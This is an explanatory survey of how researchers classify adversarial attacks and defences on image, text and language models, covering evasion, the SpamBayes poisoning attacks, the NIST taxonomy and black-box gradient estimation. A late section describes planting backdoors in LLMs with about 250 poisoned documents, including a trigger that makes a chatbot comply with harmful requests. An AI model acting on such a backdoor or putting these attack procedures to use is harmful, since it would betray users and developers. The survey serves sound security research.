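# How surveys classify adversarial attacks and defences for image and text models

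## What adversarial attacks are and how surveys came to classify them

An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of a machine-learning system that makes it fail in a way the attacker wants. Attackers may tamper with the data the system learns from, or they may alter the inputs it receives after training, such as the wording of an email, the pixels of a photograph or the surface of a road sign. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them. The field began with spam filters and similar security software in the early 2000s, moved on to image recognition and then to text, and now covers chatbots and models that handle text and pictures together. Surveys classify attacks by when they happen, what harm they are meant to cause, what the attackers know and how they may change the input. They classify defences mainly by whether the defender detects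 an altered input, transforms it before the model reads it, or trains the model to withstand it.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

Researchers first built these schemes around classifiers. A classifier is a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "stop sign" or "speed limit sign" for an image. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, written θ, and a large network has many millions of them. In supervised training, a designer collects inputs with their correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the outputs match those labels as closely as possible.

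The algorithm uses a loss function *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) to measure how far the classifier's output for *x* is from the correct label *y*. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) gives the usual convention that the loss is zero for a correct prediction and positive otherwise. Cross-entropy, a common choice, shrinks towards zero as the model assigns more probability to the correct label. Training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the collected examples.

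That search uses gradients. The gradient of the loss gives, for each adjustable number, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. During training, the inputs stay fixed and the algorithm moves the parameters against the gradient. An attacker can instead hold the parameters θ fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*, *y*). For an image, this gives one number per pixel value, which the attacker can use to decide which way to nudge that value to make the classifier more wrong. Training and attack both compute the gradient by back-propagation, as Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, so anyone who can train a network already has the main tool for attacking it.

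A spam filter that adds up word weights is the simplest case. Suppose every word has a fixed weight, positive if it is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of ordinary mail, and the filter blocks any message whose total passes a threshold. The gradient with respect to the input is then proportional to the list of weights. A spammer who knows the list misspells the heaviest words and adds some with strongly negative weights. In a neural network the gradient differs from one input to the next, so the attacker has to recompute it as the input changes. (Words, unlike pixel values, do not come in small increments, which makes the gradient awkward to use on text.)

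An adversarial example is an input that someone deliberately built to make a model err, usually by altering an input the model handles correctly. A model *f* gives the original input *x* its correct label *y*, so *f*(*x*) = *y*. The attacker adds a change η, called the perturbation, so that *f*(*x* + η) ≠ *y*, even though *y* is still the right answer. A blurry photograph that a classifier happens to get wrong is not an adversarial example, because nobody designed it to fail.

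In much of the image literature, the attacker also seeks the smallest perturbation η, measured by a norm, that fools the model. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call this a misconception when security is the concern. An attacker who can change an input up to some limit has no reason to stop at the smallest change that succeeds, and will instead change it by the full amount allowed to make the model confidently wrong.

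### A stop sign and a film review

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) set out to make a road-sign classifier label a real stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". They photographed signs at different distances and angles, added artificial variation in brightness and cropping, and searched for one pattern that lowered the average loss for the wrong label across all these views. A mask confined the pattern to patches that look like graffiti, and an extra term penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. They stuck the result on the sign as black and white stickers.

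The classifier gave the altered sign the attackers' label from all fifteen fixed camera positions, which were 5 to 40 feet away. In video from a moving car, sampled at every tenth frame, it gave that label in 84.8% of the sampled frames, while it classified an unaltered sign correctly in every sampled frame.

Retellings of the experiment tend to omit its limits. The attackers had full access to the network, and they cropped each image to the sign by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the success rate fell to an average of 70%. In a car, an object detector also has to find the sign in the scene first, and these stickers did not fool detectors of the time. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts that result from *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues answered that an improved version of their method did fool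 detectors.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example for text. A classifier labelled this sentence from a film review as negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The paper's attack, TextFooler, replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the label changed to positive.

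TextFooler needs no gradients. It ranks words by importance by deleting each in turn and recording how much the classifier's confidence drops. Starting with the most important word, it tries near-synonyms of the same part of speech, discards any that make the sentence too different from the original on an automatic similarity score, and stops once the label changes. On 1,000 film reviews from an IMDB dataset that averages 215 words a review, TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words.

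Jin and colleagues also asked people to label 100 altered sentences from a set of shorter film reviews. Their labels matched those of the original sentences 92% of the time. The other 8% may be due to inconsistent labelling or to alterations that changed a sentence's sentiment, in which case the classifier made no mistake.

Researchers report such experiments with two numbers. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack, which is 13.6% for BERT here. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, so it depends on which attempts are counted. Eykholt and colleagues count a photograph only if the classifier gets the clean sign right from the same distance and angle, which excludes errors it would have made without the stickers. The same rule applied to BERT gives a success rate of (90.9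 − 13.6) / 90.9, or 85%. The success rates that Jin and colleagues publish also fit this rule. For an older type of network, they report a drop in accuracy from 89.8% to 0.3% as a 99.7% success rate. Both measures depend on the attack as well as the model, so a stronger attack on the same model would change them.

### What a taxonomy is for

The drive-by stickers and the attack on BERT both succeeded about 85% of the time, but the match means little because the attackers faced different tasks. Eykholt and colleagues knew every parameter of their network and had to make it output one chosen label out of seventeen. Jin and colleagues could see only the classifier's predictions and confidence scores, and made an average of 1,134 queries per review. Their classifier had just two labels, so any error counted as a success. A taxonomy puts these differences under fixed headings, so readers can check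 whether two attackers faced the same task before comparing their success rates.

Defenders also need a classification of attacks. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) follows the general practice in computer security of identifying the classes of attack, testing the system against each, and strengthening it where it fails. A defence's threat model describes the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker it is meant to stop. Serban and colleagues consider a threat model essential to any meaningful discussion of security, but they add that a clear one may still describe an attacker who does not exist.

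Biggio and Roli describe a case in which a weak attack made a classifier look robust. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Even with their most aggressive strategy, only 0.025% of the malicious files evaded a nonlinear classifier, and they suspected that nonlinearity itself made the classifier robust. But the attack was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio, Roli and their co-workers soon evaded nonlinear classifiers with a gradient-based attack, and Šrndić and Laskov later used that method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too.

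A grid of categories can also reveal kinds of attack that nobody has tried. Barreno and colleagues combined three two-way distinctions into eight classes of attack and wrote a hypothetical spam scenario for each. Biggio and Roli later sorted published attacks into a smaller grid and left two cells blank. One was for attacks that alter only a trained model's inputs to make it unusable for others, and the other was for attacks that corrupt training data to extract private information.

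Both cells have since gained entries. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), list energy-latency attacks, which use only queries to make a model slow or costly to run. For generative models, they also class backdoor poisoning, which plants a hidden behaviour during training, as an attack on privacy. Barreno and colleagues had already imagined an attack for the first cell in 2010, in which an attacker floods an inbox, yet the later grid still left that cell empty, so the blank cells can't be credited with leading anyone to these attacks.

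### From spam filters to generative models

Biggio and Roli date the first work on adversarial machine learning to 2004 papers on spam filters. They also mention an even earlier demonstration that fake fingerprints made of plastic-like material could mislead biometric systems. Many papers instead date the field to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to adversarial examples against deep networks. Biggio and Roli call this the primary misconception about the field. They have some stake in the earlier date because part of the neglected work is their own, but the 2004 papers can be checked, and Serban and colleagues give the same chronology.

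One of those papers, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), treats spam filtering as a game between a spammer and the filter's designer. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that would bring a message under the filter's threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the message would earn by getting through. The designer can work out this strategy in advance and adjust the filter to it.

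Dalvi and colleagues use the term "minimum cost camouflage" for the disguise that gets past the classifier at the lowest cost to the spammer. This is essentially the adversarial example of the later image papers, except that it minimises the spammer's costs instead of the visibility of the change. Serban and colleagues remark that the first taxonomies had not yet adopted the idea of a minimal perturbation. However, the attack literature already had something close to it.

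Barreno and colleagues wrote the representative survey of this period. It covers software that separates harmful inputs from harmless ones, such as spam filters and intrusion detectors, so a classifier can make only two kinds of error, letting something harmful through or blocking something harmless. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, grew out of a 2010 talk and described an "emerging field of study" that is still called adversarial machine learning.

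Two lines of research led to attacks on deep networks. Researchers trying to evade spam and malware detectors developed the gradient attack of 2013. Szegedy and colleagues, who were trying to interpret what image networks had learned, searched for the smallest change to an image that would flip its label. They expected the object or its background to be visibly altered, but found changes that the eye could hardly detect. Serban and colleagues describe how research then broadened from systems built for security to the security of any machine learning application.

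For images, the representative survey is *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). Akhtar and Mian present it as the first comprehensive survey of these attacks in computer vision. They begin with a glossary, describe the attacks in roughly chronological order, and separate laboratory results from tests in the physical world.

Work on adversarial attacks against text models began a few years after work on image models. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) name a 2017 paper by Jia and Liang as the first on attacking deep networks for text, and describe their own survey as the first of its kind. They kept most of the scheme used to classify image attacks and adapted it to text, for instance by recording whether an attacker edits characters, words or whole sentences. In the same year,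 Xu and colleagues covered images, text and graphs in one survey.

The current reference is the NIST taxonomy, in which Vassilev and colleagues first divide the field into predictive systems, which include classifiers, and generative systems, and list the attacks on each separately. Only the generative list includes misuse, where the attacker gets around a developer's restrictions on harmful uses. The taxonomy lists models that combine text with images among the open challenges.

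The NIST taxonomy puts the literature at more than 11,354 references on the preprint server arXiv since 2021, as of July 2024, and does not attempt an exhaustive survey. In 2017, Biggio and Roli noted in a footnote that more than 150 papers had appeared on arXiv in two years. The two counts may differ in scope, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The meaning of "targeted" had meanwhile changed. Barreno and colleagues call an attack "targeted" if it is aimed at a particular input, such as a single email. Akhtar and Mian use the word for an attack that forces a particular wrong label, as the stickers did with "Speed Limit 45", and this is now the common meaning. Biggio and Roli anticipated the conflict between the two meanings and chose not to adopt the newer one. Eight years later, Vassilev and colleagues still list differences in terminology between research communities among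 the reasons for writing a standard.

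## When an attack happens and what harm it aims at

Much of the vocabulary for classifying attacks comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed three axes for describing any attack on a learning system. Barreno and colleagues expanded the scheme in 2010, and Huang and colleagues restated it in 2011 with one addition.

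### Influence, security violation and specificity

Influence describes whether an attack interferes with training. A causative attack changes the classifier by altering its training data. An exploratory attack targets a classifier that has already been trained, either by sending it inputs it will misclassify or by probing it for information.

The security violation is the kind of harm an attack aims at. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs, such as spam, past the classifier. An availability attack makes the system unusable, usually by causing it to block harmless inputs. Huang and colleagues added privacy attacks, in which the attacker learns confidential information from the classifier's responses.

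Specificity is how narrowly an attacker targets particular inputs. One attacker may care about a single email, while another only needs any one of a thousand spam messages to get through. All three papers treat specificity as a spectrum.

The definition of availability was never fully settled. In 2006, an availability attack had to cause enough false positives and false negatives to make the system unusable. By 2010, the term usually referred to causing false positives, where harmless inputs are classed as harmful. Huang and colleagues give both definitions on the same page.

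Barreno and colleagues illustrate a causative integrity attack with a spammer who wants to send the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends harmless messages made of the same words, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at which words occur cannot tell the two apart, so training on the harmless messages as legitimate mail makes it more likely to let the pitch through.

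### The game between attacker and defender

The Berkeley group also described an attack as a game. In the version Huang and colleagues give, it has four steps:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm *H*, which turns a set of labelled data into a classifier.
2. The attacker, who may know *H*, chooses one procedure for tampering with the training data, *A*(train), and another for tampering with the inputs that arrive later, *A*(eval).
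3. The defender collects training data contaminated by *A*(train) and runs *H* on it, which produces the classifier *f*.
4. New inputs arrive, contaminated by *A*(eval), and an evaluator compares each prediction *f*(*x*) with the correct label *y*.

The influence axis determines which moves the attacker can make, since an exploratory attacker has no *A*(train). The other two axes determine which errors the attacker wants. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues expressed these goals as a cost to the defender for each prediction, summed over all new inputs. The cost is high for false negatives in an integrity attack and for false positives in an availability attack. If the attack targets a particular input, only a few predictions have a high cost.

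In their version, the attacker also has different information when choosing each procedure. The attacker must choose *A*(train) before the classifier exists, so a poisoner has to guess how training will turn out. *A*(eval) can depend on the finished classifier and may include sending it queries. Regular retraining narrows this gap because the attacker can learn from earlier rounds.

Privacy attacks do not fit this game. An attacker can extract private information without causing any wrong predictions, so the comparison in step 4 would not detect the attack. Huang and colleagues call privacy violations qualitatively different and discuss them separately.

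### Two attacks on the SpamBayes filter

Spammers who try to beat a filter mostly use exploratory integrity attacks, such as misspelling suspicious words. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues instead tried causative availability attacks in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), aiming to make the filter block legitimate mail. A spammer might do this so that users give up and switch the filter off, and a company might do it so that a customer never sees a rival's bid.

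Their victim was SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter that learns a spam score for each word. If *a* is the share of spam emails that contain the word and *b* is the share of legitimate emails that contain it, the raw score is

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

The filter moves a word's score towards a neutral value when few training emails contain that word. It then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words in a message into one score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels the message legitimate if the combined score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between.

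Nelson and colleagues assume that the filter's owner retrains it periodically on incoming mail. The attacker can write any message body but cannot choose the headers, and the owner always correctly files the attack emails as spam.

In the dictionary attack, each attack email contains a very long list of words. Suppose an inbox holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and a word appears in ten of the legitimate emails and none of the spam. Its raw score is 0. Adding 101 attack emails that contain the word to the spam raises *a*, the share of spam containing it, to 101/5,101, or about 2%. The share of legitimate email containing it, *b*, is still 0.2%, so the score rises to 0.91. For a common word that appears in half the legitimate email and a fifth of the spam, the score would rise only from 0.29 to 0.30. The damage comes from rare words, and an attacker who cannot guess which ones the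 victim's next email will contain can include all of them in the list.

With a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, 101 attack emails were enough for the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The word list for this attack was the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, an early internet discussion system. Barreno and colleagues later reported fuller results for inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with attack emails making up 1% of the training set:

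| Words in the attack emails | Legitimate mail labelled legitimate | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet list | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word (simulated) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The 1% figure understates the attacker's contribution. Nelson and colleagues point out that when the Usenet attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

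The focused attack targets one future email. For example, a contractor who expects a rival to send a bid might fill the attack emails with words the bid is likely to contain, such as the names of the company and its products. In the first experiment, the attacker added 300 emails to an inbox of 5,000 and had a 30% chance of guessing each word of the target. The filter changed its label for 60% of the 20 target emails. In later tests with 1% contamination, the same chance of guessing each word moved 70% of the targets out of the "legitimate" class, mostly into "unsure". When the attacker knew every word, the filter labelled 86% of the targets spam and the rest unsure.

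Both attacks are causative availability attacks and differ only in specificity, but a defence that stops one can miss most of the other. The researchers tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which trains small classifiers with and without each new email and discards the email if including it markedly lowers accuracy. In the 2010 tests it caught every dictionary attack email. Against the focused attack, it caught only 7% of the attack emails when the attacker guessed a tenth of the words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. According to Barreno and colleagues, this is probably because a focused attack harms one future message, which may look nothing like the emails on which the defence measures accuracy.

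### Which inputs, and which wrong label

A classifier with two labels can be wrong about an input in only one way, so the Berkeley group had no reason to ask which error the attacker wanted. That question matters when there are a thousand labels, so Biggio and Roli split specificity in two. Attack specificity describes whose inputs the attacker wants misclassified, and ranges from targeted to indiscriminate. Error specificity describes which wrong label the attacker wants, and is either specific (one chosen label) or generic (any label but the right one).

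The inputs an attack targets and the errors it seeks can vary independently. For example, a camera might open a door when it recognises a member of staff. An intruder who wants to pass for the director targets a particular input and a specific error. A banned visitor who wants the camera to mistake him for anyone else also targets a particular input, but any error will do. Glasses designed to make the camera identify every wearer as the director combine indiscriminate inputs with a specific error. A saboteur who wants the camera to confuse everybody with somebody else is indiscriminate about the inputs and generic about the errors.

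The split puts the two meanings of "targeted" under separate headings. Xu and colleagues use the newer meaning, with the example of a fraudster who wants a credit model to rate him as a highly reliable client. Vassilev and colleagues keep the older meaning in "targeted poisoning", their name for corrupting training data to change the predictions on a few chosen inputs. Tests of a defence against "targeted attacks" may therefore involve either kind of attack.

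### NIST's scheme for predictive models

Vassilev and colleagues keep the three kinds of harm as the attacker's goals. In their definitions, an availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system, an integrity violation makes the system produce predictions that serve the attacker, and a privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the training data or the model.

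They then list six capabilities. The attacker may control part of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at deployment or the source code, or may be able to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is really a restriction, since it covers attackers who can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. The scheme matches attacks to capabilities roughly as follows:

| Attack | Goal | What the attacker needs |
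|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Availability | Part of the training data |
| Targeted poisoning | Integrity | Part of the training data |
| Clean-label poisoning | Availability or integrity | Part of the training data, without its labels |
| Backdoor poisoning | Integrity | Training data and later inputs, or the source code |
| Model poisoning | Availability or integrity | The model's parameters |
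| Evasion | Integrity | Later inputs; with little knowledge of the model, also queries |
| Energy-latency attack | Availability | Queries |
| Privacy attacks | Privacy | Queries |

Poisoning corrupts the training data or the model before deployment. In label flipping, the simplest method, the attacker adds examples with wrong labels, but may need a large share of the data to make the model useless. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the parameters directly. This is a particular risk in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server.

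Clean-label poisoning is for attackers who cannot choose the training labels. For instance, an attacker can upload a file to a malware database, but antivirus software labels it. The SpamBayes attacks already met this restriction, because the attack emails were spam and the filter's owner labelled them as spam. For images, one technique slightly alters a correctly labelled training picture so that the network represents it much like the attacker's target image. After training, the network tends to give the target the same label as the altered picture.

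A backdoor stays dormant until a trigger appears. Vassilev and colleagues describe BadNets, from 2017, as the first backdoor attack. The attacker stamps a small patch on some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigns that class to any image with the patch. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and later inputs. The 2006 "red herring" attack, which Huang and colleagues describe, seems to be an exception. The attacker gives every malicious program in the training data an irrelevant feature, waits for the detector to rely on it, and then releases programs without it. This is similar to a backdoor, except that the trigger is the feature's absence.

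Energy-latency attacks slow a model down with queries that take a lot of computation. An early form of the idea appears in the work of Barreno and colleagues, who noted in 2010 that some spam filters took much longer to process pictures than text. An attacker could delay everyone's mail by sending enough pictures.

Privacy attacks extract information from a model without changing its behaviour. Data reconstruction recovers the content of training records. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training set. Membership can itself be sensitive if the model was built from a study of patients with a rare disease. In one efficient method, the attacker guesses that a record was included if the model's loss on it falls below a threshold, because training lowers the loss on the training examples. Property inference estimates facts about the whole dataset, such as the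 proportion of people with some sensitive attribute. Model extraction uses queries to build a copy that performs like the original.

The NIST and Berkeley schemes use the same names for harms but define them differently. The focused attack on SpamBayes blocks a legitimate email, so Nelson and colleagues call it an availability attack. Vassilev and colleagues reserve availability poisoning for attacks that degrade the whole model and count damage to a few chosen inputs as an integrity violation. By their definitions, the focused attack would be targeted poisoning, and so an integrity attack.

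### Where surveys file poisoning and evasion

Nearly every survey distinguishes poisoning from evasion, but they place the distinction under different headings. Xu and colleagues list it under the adversary's goal, Biggio and Roli under the attacker's capability, and Vassilev and colleagues under the stage of learning when the attack happens.

Classifying poisoning as a goal confuses a method of attack with its purpose. A spammer who wants a message delivered can either poison the filter's training data or disguise the message after the filter is trained. Poisoning can also serve different goals. Xu and colleagues mention two in their definition, poor accuracy overall and wrong predictions on chosen inputs, but they put both under one heading.

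Biggio and Roli distinguish poisoning from evasion by the attacker's capability. A poisoner can manipulate both training and test data, while an evader can manipulate only test data. These definitions leave no obvious place for the dictionary attacker, who has no control over the legitimate mail that arrives later, or for someone who tampers with a model's parameters but not its data. Biggio and Roli also equate evasion with the Berkeley group's "exploratory" attacks, which included probing a classifier for information. Membership inference is exploratory in that sense, but it is not a form of evasion.

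Sorting attacks by stage works best when training ends before deployment begins, but in the real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues report, the systems kept learning after release. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016, and the company took it down within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted variants of a ransomware program to mislead the malware service VirusTotal. All these attackers reached the training data through channels open to ordinary users, so a "training-stage" label can wrongly suggest that an attacker needs access to the developer's premises. The label also omits the second half of a backdoor attack, when someone has to present the trigger.

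### A share of the data or a number of documents

None of these headings specifies how much of the training data the attacker controls, which researchers have usually expressed as a fraction. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 theorem by Kearns and Li about an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples. In general, such an attacker can prevent a learner from reliably reducing its error rate to ε if β is at least ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 1%, the threshold is just under 1% of the data.

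Large language models learn from so much web text that poisoning a fixed percentage of it would take an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need more poison as models grow. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used the standard amount of training text, about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

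The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test this, they compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

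The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work had assumed an attacker with 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

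Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in other experiments. In one, they resumed training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. In another, they fine-tuned a chatbot to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples were needed.

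If a threat model sets the attacker's share of the data at 0.1%, the number of documents the attacker can control therefore grows with the dataset. A defence that looks adequate because no attacker could reach that share may not protect against an attacker who controls 250 web pages. For backdoors of this kind, the threat model should state a number of documents. Fractions may still be the right unit for other attacks.

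SpamBayes illustrates why both a count and a fraction can be the right unit. If the inbox in the earlier example were ten times larger, with the same proportions and the same 101 attack emails, the rare word's score would reach only 0.50 instead of 0.91, because clean mail containing the same words dilutes the attack. But a word that appears in no legitimate email has *b* = 0 and a raw score of 1 however large the inbox is. Only the pull towards neutral lowers its score, and that pull depends on the number of emails containing the word. A backdoor trigger resembles such a word, since clean documents hardly ever contradict what the model learns about it. Neural networks do not learn by this formula, but the analogy suggests that a count suits rare triggers and a fraction suits attacks on a model's general accuracy.

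The study was limited to narrow backdoors and to models with at most 13 billion parameters. More complex behaviour might take more poisoned examples. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poison. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training would survive the later training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe. They describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive, and they do not claim to have shown a complete attack on a deployed model.

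## What the attacker knows and can query

The contractor who attacked SpamBayes did more damage when he could guess more words of the rival's bid. Knowledge also limits an attacker who only alters inputs to a trained model, because computing a gradient requires the model's parameters, which an outsider rarely has. Surveys call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, gray-box if the knowledge is partial and black-box if it is minimal. They divide black-box attacks further by what the model returns in response to queries.

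### Four components of knowledge

Biggio and Roli break knowledge of a classifier into four components and write it as

θ = (*D*, *X*, *f*, *w*).

*D* is the training data. *X* is the feature set, meaning the properties of an input that the classifier works from, such as which words an email contains. *f* is the learning algorithm, including the loss it minimises, and *w* is the trained parameters. (Elsewhere θ usually stands for the parameters and *f* for the trained classifier.) A hat marks a component that the attacker can only approximate:

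| Case | Training data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | *D* | *X* | *f* | *w* |
| Gray-box with surrogate data | *D̂* | *X* | *f* | *ŵ* |
| Gray-box with a surrogate learner | *D̂* | *X* | *f̂* | *ŵ* |
| Black-box | *D̂* | *X̂* | *f̂* | *ŵ* |

Suppose a company runs SpamBayes. The code is public, but the word scores depend on the company's own mail. Someone who has copied the whole installation, including the mail, is a white-box attacker. An outsider who knows which filter the company uses can collect similar mail and run the same code on it to get approximate scores, which is the gray-box case with surrogate data. An outsider who knows only that the filter looks at words has to train a different word-based filter as a stand-in. Biggio and Roli also include in this case an attacker who knows the algorithm but attacks an easier model because the original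 is too hard to optimise against. A black-box attacker also has to guess which features the filter uses.

Biggio and Roli call this last case "zero-knowledge", but they argue that every attacker knows something. Anyone who attacks a classifier knows what it is for. A network that sorts pictures of animals must have learned from such pictures, and its features are pixels. The attacker also needs some idea of which changes will affect the features. For instance, some malware detectors run a program and record its behaviour. Adding code that never executes has no effect on such a detector, so an attacker who tried only that could query it indefinitely and learn nothing. Because the attacker always has some knowledge of this kind, the last row of the table has hats instead of blanks.

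Vassilev and colleagues say that black-box attackers have minimal knowledge of the system and sometimes none. Their NIST definition covers knowledge of how the model was built and trained, whereas Biggio and Roli also count what anyone could infer from its purpose, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

More seriously, the notation has no place for the model's answers. An earlier version of the scheme, in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in 2014), listed feedback from the classifier as a fifth component of knowledge. Biggio and Roli later describe attackers who use the labels or confidence scores that a model returns, but they leave this feedback out of θ, and Vassilev and colleagues list query access as a capability. Two attackers with the same θ can therefore face very different tasks if one sees a probability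 for every class and the other sees no output at all.

### Three meanings of "gray-box"

Biggio and Roli's gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the algorithm but doesn't have the training data or the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues use the term for everything between white-box and black-box, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, or one who knows the parameters but not the training data. Xu and colleagues instead use it for an attacker who has white-box access while training a generator, a network that turns inputs into adversarial examples, and then runs the generator without access to the model.

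These differences affect what an attacker can do. The gradient with respect to the input depends on the model's architecture and parameters but not on its training data, so an attacker who lacks only the training data can compute the same gradients as a white-box attacker and is equally capable of evasion. The training data does matter for membership inference, because an attacker who holds it already knows which examples it contains. Xu and colleagues' attacker also has the true gradients, but only while training the generator. Biggio and Roli's attacker must use a surrogate model throughout. A defence reported to withstand "gray-box attacks" may have been tested against any of these attackers.

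*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) found similar inconsistencies in papers from the leading security conferences. On a conference poster, Apruzzese and colleagues quote one paper whose "white box" attacker has no access to the training data, and another that uses "gray-box" for nearly the same attacker, who knows almost everything except the training data. They also quote one paper whose black-box attacker has no surrogate dataset, and another whose black-box attacker has ready-made models for the same task. They recommend dropping the colour terms and defining the attacker's knowledge precisely.

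### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who doesn't have the model's parameters can estimate the gradient from its scores, search for the boundary between classes using only its labels, or prepare the attack on a different model. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers that use or combine these methods.

In a score-based attack, the model returns a confidence score for each class. The textbook way to estimate a gradient from such scores is by finite differences:

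1. The attacker takes an input *x* made up of *d* numbers and picks a small step *h*.
2. The attacker raises one of the numbers by *h* and queries the model, then lowers it by *h* and queries again. Each answer gives a value of the loss. With cross-entropy, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label.
3. The difference between the two losses, divided by 2*h*, estimates how steeply the loss rises with that number: *gᵢ* ≈ [*L*(*x* + *h*·*eᵢ*) − *L*(*x* − *h*·*eᵢ*)] / 2*h*, where *eᵢ* is 1 in position *i* and 0 everywhere else.
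4. After doing this for all *d* numbers, the attacker moves *x* a little in the direction that raises the loss and starts again from the new *x*.

Each gradient takes 2*d* queries, where *d* is the number of values in the image. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries. An image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries. Ten steps on the larger image would take more than three million queries.

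Vassilev and colleagues write that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries in all. That is less than a sixth of the queries needed to estimate a single gradient for the small image, so these techniques cannot be working through the pixels one at a time.

The attacker can use fewer queries by changing all the pixels at once. The attacker picks a random pattern *u* the size of the image, queries *x* + *hu* and *x* − *hu* with a small *h*, and gets the slope of the loss in the direction of *u*. Multiplying *u* by that slope gives a crude estimate of the gradient, and averaging over 50 patterns takes 100 queries for an image of any size. The average is noisy, more so for large images, but the attacker only needs a direction in which the loss tends to rise. Much of the later work that Suya and colleagues review aims to improve on purely random patterns.

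Other attackers do not use the gradient. In random search, they try a random change and keep it if the scores move toward their goal, or discard it if not. Suya and colleagues consider efficient random search the state of the art when the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed, is fixed. The best-known example is the Square Attack, which alters square patches of an image.

### Searching with labels only

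Many systems return a label and no scores. Finite differences then fail, because a tiny change to the input almost never changes the label, and the estimated slope is zero. The label carries information only near the boundary where it switches from one class to another. A decision-based attack therefore begins on the wrong side of that boundary and works back towards the original image:

1. The attacker finds an image that already gets the desired wrong label. To have a cat labelled "dog", this can be a photograph of a dog.
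2. The attacker blends the dog photograph with the cat photograph and queries the mixture halfway between them. If the label is "dog", the attacker tries a mixture closer to the cat, and if not, one closer to the dog. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the photographs.
3. From that point, the attacker tries small random steps that lead closer to the cat, and keeps only those after which the label is still "dog".
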